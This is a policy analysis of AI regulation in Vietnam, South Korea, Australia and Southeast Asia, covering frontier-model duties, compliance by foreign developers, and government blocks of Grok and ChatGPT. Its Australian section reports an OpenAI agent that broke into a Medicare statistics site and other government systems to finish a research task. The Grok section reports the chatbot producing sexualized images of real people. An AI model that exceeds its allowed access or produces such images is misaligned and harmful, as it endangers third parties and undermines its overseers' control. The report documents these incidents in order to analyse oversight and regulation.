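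The provider of such a model had to evaluate it with standardized methods and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider also had to keep the model secure, report serious incidents and, if the model met the criteria for influence or scale, notify the authorities before putting it on the market. Officials could demand fixes, suspend the model or ban it from Vietnam. Purely internal training and testing remained exempt, so the duties would have applied once the developer wanted to sell the model.

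These articles closely resembled the EU's rules for general-purpose models, as Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* noted at the time. Developers would probably have answered them with tests and documents already prepared for Europe. Vietnam therefore mainly lost the legal right to ask for the results and act on them, rather than additional safety testing. That right could have been useful if Vietnamese officials had noticed a problem that others had missed, or if the EU had later weakened its own rules.

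Vietnam's final law copies the European approach to uses of AI but leaves out the European duties on the most capable models. Baker McKenzie calls the law a clear example of the Brussels Effect, which fairly describes its sections on risk levels and transparency.

The table compares the main provisions with their earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | October 2025: risk assessment and documentation, plus adversarial testing for systemic-risk models | No separate duties |
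| Filing | October 2025: registration compulsory for high-risk systems and voluntary for others | Notification compulsory for high- and medium-risk systems |
| Foreign providers of medium-risk systems | October 2025: a legal representative or contact point in Vietnam | No local contact required |
| Liability for high-risk systems | October 2025: providers and deployers both liable, with compulsory insurance or similar cover | Deployer pays first; insurance encouraged |
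| Data localization | A duty in a version before late November 2025 | Removed |
| Fines | Bill before the National Assembly: up to 2 percent of revenue | Left to a government decree |
| Local operations | February 2026 draft decree: a requirement for foreign providers | Left out of the decree |

A single new draft made several of the biggest changes. Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, reported on November 25 that it had removed data localization and registration requirements for foreign providers and reduced the duties on general-purpose models. The draft followed a discussion in the National Assembly, according to MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law*. The October 10 text had no explicit duty to store data in Vietnam, so the localization requirement must have come from another version.

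The draft decree of February 9, 2026 included the local operations rule, but the text that the prime minister signed on April 30 left it out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The law's own requirement that providers of certified systems have a local presence remains in force, without further explanation. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that the final decree also gave companies more time to report incidents.

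Some changes made the law stricter for companies. A chatbot provider no longer needs a local representative, but it now has to notify the ministry, which the October draft only encouraged. Companies also got less time to comply. The draft would have delayed the full duties on high-risk systems until mid-2027, with two more years for systems already in use. The final law required new systems to comply from March 2026, though Decision 33 later gave some of them more time.

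### Fines that came and went

The draft that Baker McKenzie reviewed in autumn 2025 allowed fines based on a company's global revenue. The October 10 text left such fines out. They were back by late November, but the final law dropped them again. These reversals look more like the work of drafters who were short of time and hadn't settled the question than a steady retreat under industry pressure.

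VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported maximum fines for organizations of 2 billion dong in ordinary cases, 2 percent of the previous year's revenue in severe cases and 2 percent of global revenue for repeat offenders. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* put the ordinary maximum at a little over $75,800, which is less than Anthropic's average revenue per minute in the second quarter of 2026.

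Two percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $92 million. That is more than the company may have earned that year in South Korea, which the rough estimate given earlier put at about $70 million, and Vietnam is probably a smaller market. A fine of this size could have made leaving Vietnam a serious option. But Dinh reported that the fine based on global revenue applied only to repeat violations involving prohibited systems, such as those designed to manipulate people, so a developer would not have faced it for filing a careless risk assessment.

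The final law allows administrative penalties and criminal prosecution but sets no amounts. It leaves the administrative penalties to the government, and Baker McKenzie explains that under Vietnamese practice, fines become enforceable only once the government issues a decree on sanctions. In the decision model from the previous section, that decree largely determines F, the cost of enforcement to the developer. However, the ministry can order a suspension under the law itself, without the decree, and a long suspension would probably cost a developer far more than a fine of $76,000.

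### Lobbying or timing?

Foreign technology companies had asked for many of the changes made to the draft. BSA, a software industry group, filed comments on October 20 urging the ministry to concentrate obligations on high-risk systems (BSA, 2025). About five weeks later, the new draft cut the duties on general-purpose models.

On February 27, CCIA (2026), a US association of computer and communications companies, asked for an 18-month moratorium on the law. It argued that Vietnam had not finished its implementing rules and still needed to build the capacity to assess AI systems, and it pointed to the grace periods in the EU and South Korea. The law still took effect on March 1. It already gave existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, but it gave no extra time for new products.

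The May letter came from BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Chamber of Commerce in Hanoi and two other groups. They asked for 18 to 24 months for new systems. They also asked the government to "reinstate" an exemption from penalties for first offenses, which suggests that an earlier version of the decree contained one. They wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the high-risk and medium-risk categories unless a specific use justified it. To support their requests, they cited the trade framework that Vietnam and the United States had announced in October 2025.

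Decision 33, issued six weeks later, met some of these requests. It lists no system merely for being general-purpose. It also allows some time to comply, though much less than the groups wanted. Listed systems that start operating within six months of August 15, 2026 have until March 1, 2027. But the decision still uses numerical limits, which the groups opposed. One entry applies only at international airports with more than five million passengers a year, and the loan entry depends on the size of the loan.

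The changes followed the companies' requests, but this record doesn't show that the requests caused them. Vietnam had its own reasons to go easier on developers. The final law devotes chapters to AI infrastructure, domestic technology, startups and a national development fund, and the government hopes to attract foreign investment. Members of the National Assembly were also pressing for changes. The day before the vote, *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (Nam Anh, 2025) reported that many deputies wanted more clarity on the fund, the national AI committee and protection for vulnerable groups, none of which was a main complaint of the foreign companies.

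Lobbying probably had some influence, since CCIA thanked the government for consulting industry closely. An official explanation of why the drafters removed the articles on general-purpose models would be better evidence, as would an early version marked up with the companies' comments.

### When compliance will become visible

Chatbots that were already operating when the law took effect have until March 1, 2027, to comply, so if OpenAI or Google had not filed for ChatGPT or Gemini by December 2026, that would not show that it was ignoring the law. New products get no grace period unless they are on the high-risk list. Oddly, this means that a bank that launches an automated lender in September 2026 has until March to comply, while a company that launches an ordinary medium-risk chatbot on the same day has to file before the launch.

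Listed systems in healthcare, education and finance that were running before August 15, 2026, have until September 1, 2027, to comply. The ministry can order any system to stop sooner if it finds a risk of serious harm.

When filings begin, they will be weak evidence of safety practice, because a developer could submit an accurate file on time without having run any new tests. Its response to an official request for logs or training data would be better evidence.

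### The rest of the region

Vietnam's larger neighbors have moved more slowly. Malaysia's government is preparing an AI Governance Bill. Indonesia has two draft presidential regulations, one for a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. Presidential regulations rank below statutes in Indonesia and can't create criminal penalties, so even once signed they would give the government limited power over a foreign company. Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted the public in 2025 on principles for an AI law, and members of the Philippine Congress have introduced several AI bills.

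Singapore, by contrast, relies mainly on voluntary guidance, such as its 2024 governance framework for generative AI. Its government has more technical expertise than most in the region, but developers are free to disregard the framework.

Drafts and guidelines like these don't yet give a developer a legal reason to change a model. If Malaysia and Indonesia followed Vietnam's final law, developers would mainly have to file more forms and perhaps add more labels. If the region's governments ever wanted a shared rule on testing the most capable models, they could start from the articles that Vietnam abandoned in 2025.

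## South Korea and Australia: rules aimed at the most advanced models

South Korea has enacted the kind of rule that Vietnam's drafters removed. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, places safety duties on AI systems that took an enormous amount of computation to train and could do widespread harm. Australia has no such law yet. But in November 2026 its government announced one with more demanding duties, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, for example by browsing the web and running programs.)

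Most of the Korean act supports the AI industry or sets rules on transparency and "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, and has little to do with frontier models. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration expects transparency to be the first problem for most foreign companies. They must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and they may have to label what it produces. A logo or pop-up can be enough inside a chatbot or game, but an image or video that users can download and share needs a clearer label. A developer can do all of this in the Korean version of its app, which puts these rules at step 2 on the scale from 0 to 4.

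### The three conditions in Article 32

Article 32 is the part of the act that concerns safety practice. A company that it covers must look for risks while it develops and runs an AI system, assess them and reduce them. It must set up a way to monitor incidents and respond to them, and it must submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article for the technology site ZDNet Korea, the act's enforcement decree limits these duties to systems that meet all of three conditions:

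- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations in total to train it.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A company could meet a duty to "assess" risk by writing a careful document, without running new experiments. That may be why Schwab and colleagues didn't count South Korea among the places that legally require model evaluations. Still, Article 32 covers development as well as use, and it gives the ministry a right to see results. Vietnam's final law does neither for a general-purpose model.

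The first condition is a threshold for training compute. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. The decree counts cumulative training, so a long extra round of training could push the same model over.

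A large developer can reach 10²⁶ operations quickly. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If a company gets 40 percent of that in practice, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $210 million, less than 3 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025.

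Some models probably passed the threshold before the law took effect. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, five times the Korean threshold. Yet the South Korean government said around the time the law took effect that no model qualified.

The two positions are hard to reconcile on computation alone. Developers of the largest models seldom publish how much computation they used, so the ministry may have doubted the outside estimates or declined to rely on them. It may also have decided that the systems did not meet another condition. A developer can hardly deny that its flagship model is state of the art, but whether a system's effects are "wide and serious" is largely a matter of judgment. Officials could accept that Grok 4 is above the threshold and still conclude that the chatbot built on it doesn't endanger lives or rights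 on that scale.

Article 32 is much narrower than its threshold suggests, because someone must also decide that the system could cause serious and widespread harm. That is largely what the risk assessment is supposed to find out. A rule based on computation alone would cover a new model automatically once its training had used enough computation. In a mid-November 2026 article, 김 described the duty alongside European and American ones but named no model or developer that had come under it.

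If the ministry decided that ChatGPT or Claude was covered, the developer could probably take most of its submission from its safety framework, a published description of the severe risks it tests for and how it handles them. It could add the reports it prepares for European regulators. That would be nominal compliance (step 1), unless Korean officials found a gap in the tests and insisted that the company fill it.

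### Penalties and the grace period

The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has also said that it will generally hold off on fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, until late January 2027 or later. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

During the grace period, a company that ignores the law therefore runs almost no risk of a penalty. Even if the ministry afterward fined every company that ignored the law, each fine could be less than a company would pay a Korean law firm in a year. The ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a practice, and obeying could cost far more than the fine. But the penalty for disobeying is also a fine, with the same ceiling.

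The act therefore relies mostly on companies wanting good relations with the government, which can be a strong motive in South Korea. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the ministry in October 2025 that covers AI in the public sector, training for AI workers and data centers. In spring 2026 the two sides were also discussing Korean participation in an OpenAI cybersecurity program. A company with plans like these has reasons besides a $20,000 fine to avoid a public dispute.

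### Who has named a representative?

The act's rule on local representatives is a good test of how much this motive achieves. Article 36 requires large foreign AI companies to name a person or firm in South Korea to answer to the ministry, and to report the choice on a ministry form. Doing so requires no technical judgment or changes to any model. If a company hasn't complied, engineering cost or difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

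The duty applies to a foreign company that meets any one of three size thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea, measured over the last three months of the year

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was almost seven times the first threshold. The rule can also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order.

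The exporters' guide describes the rule as one for companies with no address or office in South Korea, but the ministry reads it more broadly. An official said a company may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary, as long as the headquarters abroad operates the product, because the requirement depends on who runs the service. ZDNet Korea reported the comments on August 7 in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026).

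More than six months after the law took effect, only Anthropic had both named a representative and completed the filing. Google had submitted its form and was correcting it at the ministry's request, while OpenAI and others had not finished. Little had changed since the spring, when DigitalToday reporter Son found that Anthropic was the only foreign company to have reported a representative. Anthropic had named its Korean subsidiary, with a legal executive from its headquarters as the responsible person, and listed the contact details in its privacy policy.

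OpenAI said in the spring that it would comply, and a ministry official confirmed that the rule applies to it. The official attributed the delays to companies still working out details, such as how much authority a representative should have. The companies worried less about the penalty than about how compliance might affect their contracts and their position under international law. For instance, a foreign company might fear that having an agent with broad powers in Seoul would make it easier for Korean customers to sue it there over the services it sells them.

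People in the industry gave two other explanations. The large developers had been talking to the ministry about the act since before it took effect and had joined discussions on improving it, so they saw no urgent need for an official contact point. Some may also have been waiting to see whether the rule would change. In May 2026 a group of legislators led by Cho In-cheol proposed an amendment that would require companies to give their Korean subsidiary priority when choosing a representative, report any change of representative, and keep a named person reachable at all times. A public agency has also commissioned a study on how to define the representative's duties.

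These explanations are plausible, and none suggests open defiance. But the ministry wants the filings because informal contact isn't enough. It regards a representative as the minimum needed for regulators and users to know whom to contact, and it planned to bring the main foreign companies together before the end of 2026 to press them to file. The representative would also submit a developer's Article 32 results, which the ministry would otherwise have to chase through the same informal channels.

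### The same company, under a stricter deadline

OpenAI handled a similar Korean rule differently. A revision to the Personal Information Protection Act, the country's privacy law, took effect on October 2, 2025. It requires a foreign company that already needs a privacy representative to appoint its own Korean subsidiary, if it has one. A week earlier, the Personal Information Protection Commission had told 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to replace their outside representatives, such as law firms, by April 2, 2026. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on April 1.

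| | AI Basic Act | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company must name | A representative in South Korea | Its own Korean subsidiary, if it has one |
| How it complies | Files a form, which the ministry can send back for correction | States the name in its privacy policy |
| Timing | In force January 22, 2026; no fines for at least a year | Six months of guidance, ending April 2, 2026 |
| OpenAI's record | Not finished in August 2026 | Done on April 1, 2026 |

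The deadline seems to have made the difference. The privacy commission had written to OpenAI, told it exactly whom to appoint, and was checking compliance through investigations. The AI ministry said the duty applied immediately but penalties would come later, and most companies seem to have planned for the later date.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI already had a privacy representative and could replace it by editing a web page, whereas the AI act required it to set up a new role whose powers were still unclear and get a ministry to accept the paperwork. Neither the vague rule nor the small penalty fully explains OpenAI's delay, since Anthropic faced both and still filed. Perhaps Anthropic, which was already presenting itself as the more safety-minded company, expected to gain more from being first. In the decision model, that would make the cost of the precedent (E) negative.

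Even full compliance would only be step 1, and a ministry that needs most of a year to collect a form from OpenAI would probably struggle to get the company to rerun a dangerous-capability test.

### South Korea is more likely to clarify than to tighten

The government doesn't seem to want a fight over Article 32. On November 6, 2026, the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted principles for future AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones. For companies, they should focus on clarifying existing standards and add new duties only as an exception. The committee was reacting to the 477 bills mentioning AI that legislators had introduced in about 29 months.

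Under the principles, the committee still wants fast legislation if misuse of AI begins to endanger lives or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it. It has also set up a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan. The principles or the task force's proposals could lead to a broader Article 32, but they don't commit the government to one.

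Korean experts have identified agents as one weak point in the act. At a seminar in Seoul on November 16, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service argued that the act doesn't adequately divide responsibility between the company that develops an AI system and the company that operates it. An agent can make many decisions in a short time, so investigators need records to reconstruct what happened (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Jeong also wanted costs and benefits assessed before any new rule. By then, an agent had already caused an incident of this kind in Australia, and the government there was much less patient.

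### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models normally have. These details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on November 23, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline.

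The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. The agent also got into three other government systems that month, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a summary of official documents and press reports by the news blog Bot Mutiny.

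On September 24, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The document attributes the incident to "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model during an internet research task. "Mis-aligned" means that the model acted in a way its developer didn't intend; nobody had told it to break into anything.

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, 29 days later, on September 10. It sent the message to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

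A reporting law would have shortened only part of this delay. If Australia had required notice to a staffed office within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have reported by August 15, almost four weeks sooner, and its message would not have sat in a public inbox. But the law would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, developers would have to change their safety practices and monitor their agents while they are running, including in internal tests.

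The case also shows why withdrawal and geofencing give a country little protection against this kind of incident. The agent wasn't part of a product that OpenAI sold in Australia. Even if ChatGPT had been unavailable there, or Australia had blocked it, an internal agent could still have reached the Medicare site from OpenAI's own computers.

### What OpenAI changed before any law existed

OpenAI published an apology on September 29, saying it should have handled its response better. A few days later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared with Anthropic before the Australian parliament's committee on AI. Kwon apologized again and described new internal measures for dealing with agents that behave in unintended ways (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, October 6).

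If those measures govern how OpenAI runs its agents in training and testing, they belong at step 4. OpenAI adopted them within weeks of the incident becoming public. No Australian AI law required them, and Australia had not yet announced its plan for incident reporting and outside evaluation.

Australia deserves only part of the credit for the change, though. OpenAI had found a serious failure in its own systems and would have had good reasons to fix it wherever the breached website was located. Customers and American officials would also have wanted reassurance. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where it was sure to attract international attention. White's report on the announcement, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, describes the breach as the first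 publicly known case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction.

Australia's parliament did get a public explanation from a senior executive. A committee can get one even if its country is a small part of the company's market, as long as the company cares how a refusal would look.

### The plan announced in November

Australia had been moving toward AI legislation before the breach. In July 2026, Albanese promised national AI standards, a move that Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a significant policy pivot. The standards were to cover data centers' energy use and payment for Australian creators whose work AI companies use. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them for a bill in early 2027. The government presented the standards mainly as a condition of investment. In the prime minister's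 accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, industry minister Tim Ayres spoke of making sure that AI investments are "on Australia's terms".

The Medicare incident added frontier safety to that agenda. On November 10, Albanese said the legislation would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia and create a regulator able to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials said the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent evaluations of models.

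The table lists the six duties under consideration, which Bot Mutiny takes from press reports, next to the nearest existing duties that 김 describes in larger markets.

| Proposed duty in Australia | Nearest duty in a larger market |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | EU: protect the model and its facilities from cyberattack |
| Identify and manage serious risks from models | EU: test models, assess risks and reduce them |
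| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | EU: report serious incidents; New York, from 2027: within 72 hours |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | No direct equivalent listed |
| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | California, and New York from 2027 |
| Respond to updated standards as the technology changes | No direct equivalent listed |

Four of the six duties would add little for a developer that already complies with the rules in Europe, California and New York. It would have to send copies of its documents to the Australian government, perhaps adapted to a different form. Those four duties would matter more if the larger jurisdictions weakened their rules.

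The biggest addition in an Australian law would be independent evaluation. The EU mostly relies on developers to test their own models, although its regulators can evaluate a model themselves in some circumstances. Several developers also voluntarily give government testers access to their models, and OpenAI has an agreement with South Korea's AI safety institute. An Australian law would make such access a condition of doing business in Australia.

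The reporting duty may also turn out to be broader than others. The government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. One is to consider compulsory reporting, within a set time, of both misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to encourage reports of near misses, with legal protection for companies that disclose them suggested as one way to do so. The model is an existing Australian scheme that limits how officials may use what companies tell them about a cyberattack.

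These details matter because the Medicare breach did little measurable damage, and Albanese called its direct implications minor. A law that covers only serious harm might not have required OpenAI to report the breach, even though it showed that an internal agent would break into a website to finish a research task. A rule on misaligned behavior would require a report because of what the agent did, regardless of how much harm resulted.

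Such a rule would be difficult to write. Models misbehave constantly in testing, often because researchers are trying to make them. If developers had to report every case, the regulator would receive more trivial reports than it could handle, but a developer allowed to decide which cases were important might leave out the embarrassing ones. A workable rule might cover only behavior that reaches a computer outside the developer's control, as the Medicare agent's did.

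### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The review also asks the attorney-general's department to consider changes to criminal law, such as criminal penalties for extreme breaches of the new regulations. Another possible change is an offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model they develop from causing harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew it was coming. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

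This could influence safety practice more than a filing duty would, because a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable. The court might compare a developer with its competitors on how it isolates test agents from the internet or how quickly it reviews their actions. A cautious developer would want to be able to justify its practices before anything went wrong.

A developer can avoid future regulatory fines by leaving the market, but an offense based on harm in Australia might apply even to a company with no customers there. Australia might not be able to enforce a judgment against a San Francisco firm with no local assets. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are too rich for fines to work and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Criminal liability would be a much more serious threat to executives who want to travel or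 do business abroad.

But no such offense exists yet. The recommendation is for officials to explore options, and the government hasn't said what form a change would take. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Prime Minister Albanese didn't directly answer reporters who asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws.

### Would developers accept outside evaluation?

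Australia is too small a market for a developer to train a separate model for it, but letting an institute test an existing model costs relatively little. The developer only has to provide access, staff time and some protection for its secrets. Even a small market's revenue could probably cover the expense.

The precedent could burden developers far more. If Australia gets compulsory access, South Korea, Brazil and Canada might ask for the same, each with its own tests and timetable. A developer that releases a new model every few months might have to wait for a dozen institutes. It could then launch late in the countries that insist on testing first, or offer them one shared evaluation. A shared evaluation would help the governments, since none of them has many people who can do this work.

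The timing of the tests is also undecided. If the institute sees a model only after its worldwide release, it can find problems but can't stop the launch. If the law requires an evaluation before release in Australia, the developer can start selling everywhere else in the meantime. A serious finding could still have effects abroad, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected compulsory risk assessments to have. For example, if an Australian tester found that a model would break into websites to finish a task, the finding would matter for American users too.

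Australia needs people who can make such a finding. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where they were in the government's plan. The government has kept the full report of the rapid review secret, apparently for national security reasons, so any assessment in it of Australia's testing capacity isn't public. The announcement left open which companies would count as frontier developers and when the duties would begin. *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes all of these measures as proposals, and the companies will have a chance to argue for narrower ones before the bill reaches parliament in 2027.

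## Blocking an AI service: Grok, ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's fines are too small to trouble a frontier developer, and Australia hasn't set up its new regulator yet. But a government can block an AI service without an AI law or an AI regulator. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, which also answers requests on Elon Musk's social network, X.

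Two earlier cases came close to a block. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there for four weeks. In 2025 DeepSeek's app was unavailable in South Korean app stores for ten weeks while the privacy regulator examined it. Grok, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all came back after the companies made changes.

### Grok in January 2026

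Around New Year, people on X found they could ask Grok to undress someone in a photo, often by putting the person in a bikini. The New York Times (2026) later estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images made over 11 days and judged 12,995 of the sample to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualized images in all, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

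Neither figure is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images and didn't look at the prompts. Its total therefore mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of invented ones. The Times published its estimate on January 22, after the blocks were in place.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8. It demanded technical measures to prevent illegal images, according to the national news agency Bernama. X replied on January 7 and 9, mainly by describing how users could report images. The MCMC found the replies insufficient because they didn't address the risks in how Grok was designed and run.

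On January 9, xAI limited image editing to paying users. Subscribers could still edit photos to undress strangers, and Grok's website still produced graphic images for free (Futurism, 2026, citing Wired).

Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. It was the first state to act directly against the service, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Alexander Sabar, who oversees online services at Indonesia's communications ministry, said that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents (Michigan Public, 2026). Malaysia followed on January 11, and the Philippines soon after. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said that the restriction covered only Grok, not the rest of X, and that its length would depend on how far X complied with Malaysian law (Bernama).

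On January 14, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. It also promised to geoblock the image feature where the results were illegal, according to *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* from the news aggregator Particle.news.

Malaysian officials met representatives of X on January 21 and lifted the restriction on Grok on January 23, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026). The MCMC said it had taken X's "clarifications and initial confirmations" into account and would keep monitoring the service, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that the Philippines had also restored access by the weekend of January 24. It included Indonesia too, but the Indonesian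 ministry did not announce its decision until February 1.

Indonesia restored access to Grok based on a written commitment from X. The company said it had strengthened technical safeguards, limited certain features, tightened internal policies and set up procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported that Sabar called the commitment a basis for evaluation and said access remained conditional. The block lasted 22 days, compared with 12 in Malaysia.

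None of the three governments needed an AI law to block Grok. Malaysia relied on section 233 of its 1998 Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene material sent over networks. Fahmi also cited the newer Online Safety Act. Indonesia used its powers over online content. Both countries restrict pornography by law (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The Philippines had no AI law, only bills before its Congress.

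### How much did the blocks achieve?

X's most useful change, restricting the use of Grok to undress real people in images, applied to users in general, which makes it step 3 on the scale from 0 to 4. The earlier limit to paying users is also step 3, although it did little to protect anyone. The geoblock is step 2 because it applies only where local law forbids the images. It gives a smaller economy some benefit from an existing content law, provided X interprets that law as the country's courts would.

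Southeast Asian states were the first to make Grok unavailable, and RSIS sees the episode as a turning point at which they became early movers in regulating AI. But authorities in larger markets had already been pressing X for days. Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI* reports that by the time of the first block, the European Commission had announced an investigation, French ministers had reported X to prosecutors, India had sent a formal notice and Britain's online safety regulator had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI. Australia and Brazil were also investigating, according to TechSpot (2026), as were authorities in the United States, where California took up the matter.

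The limit to paying users came a day before the first block, so the blocks can't have caused it, though the threat of one might have. The blocks are a more plausible cause of the January 14 changes. On January 7 and 9, X was still pointing Malaysia to its reporting tools, but by January 14 it had adopted technical restrictions of the kind Malaysia had demanded. However, Britain, the EU and India wanted much the same thing, and losing those markets would have hurt X more.

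The blocks probably made the change come sooner, though X would probably have had to restrict the feature anyway. They hurt X immediately, while the other governments were still asking questions, and made it harder for those governments to settle for less. On this evidence, the governments brought about the worldwide change together, and Southeast Asia contributed more than its share of X's revenue would suggest.

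The later assurances are easier to attribute because X gave them to particular governments, but they may have added little. X had already announced two of the four items in the Indonesian commitment, technical safeguards and feature limits, on January 14. The other two, internal policies and incident response, could be real changes to safety practice, but a written promise is weak evidence of that, so for now they count as nominal compliance.

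It is also unclear whether the safeguards held. After the January restrictions, CCDH checked the sexualized images of minors in its sample and found 29 percent still online, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. That is a serious failure to remove old images, but it doesn't show whether Grok would make new ones. To find out, someone would have to try the same prompts before and after the changes, from Jakarta and from a country without a ban. Malaysia's statement on lifting the block relies on what X told the regulator.

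### Italy stops ChatGPT

The Italian case began on March 20, 2023, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The fault could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Italian regulator, the Garante, opened an inquiry that soon went beyond the leak. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people it was training models on their data, had no legal basis for doing so and didn't check whether users were children. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

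On March 30 the Garante issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported that OpenAI itself took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It could hardly answer an Italian user's question without processing data. The Garante didn't ask internet providers to block the service.

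Unlike Malaysia, Italy was enforcing a law that applied across the EU, which gave it more influence than its size suggests. A company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's privacy regulator. OpenAI had no recognized base in the EU at the time, so every national regulator could act against it separately. If OpenAI had left Italy, it might have met the same objections in France or Germany a few weeks later.

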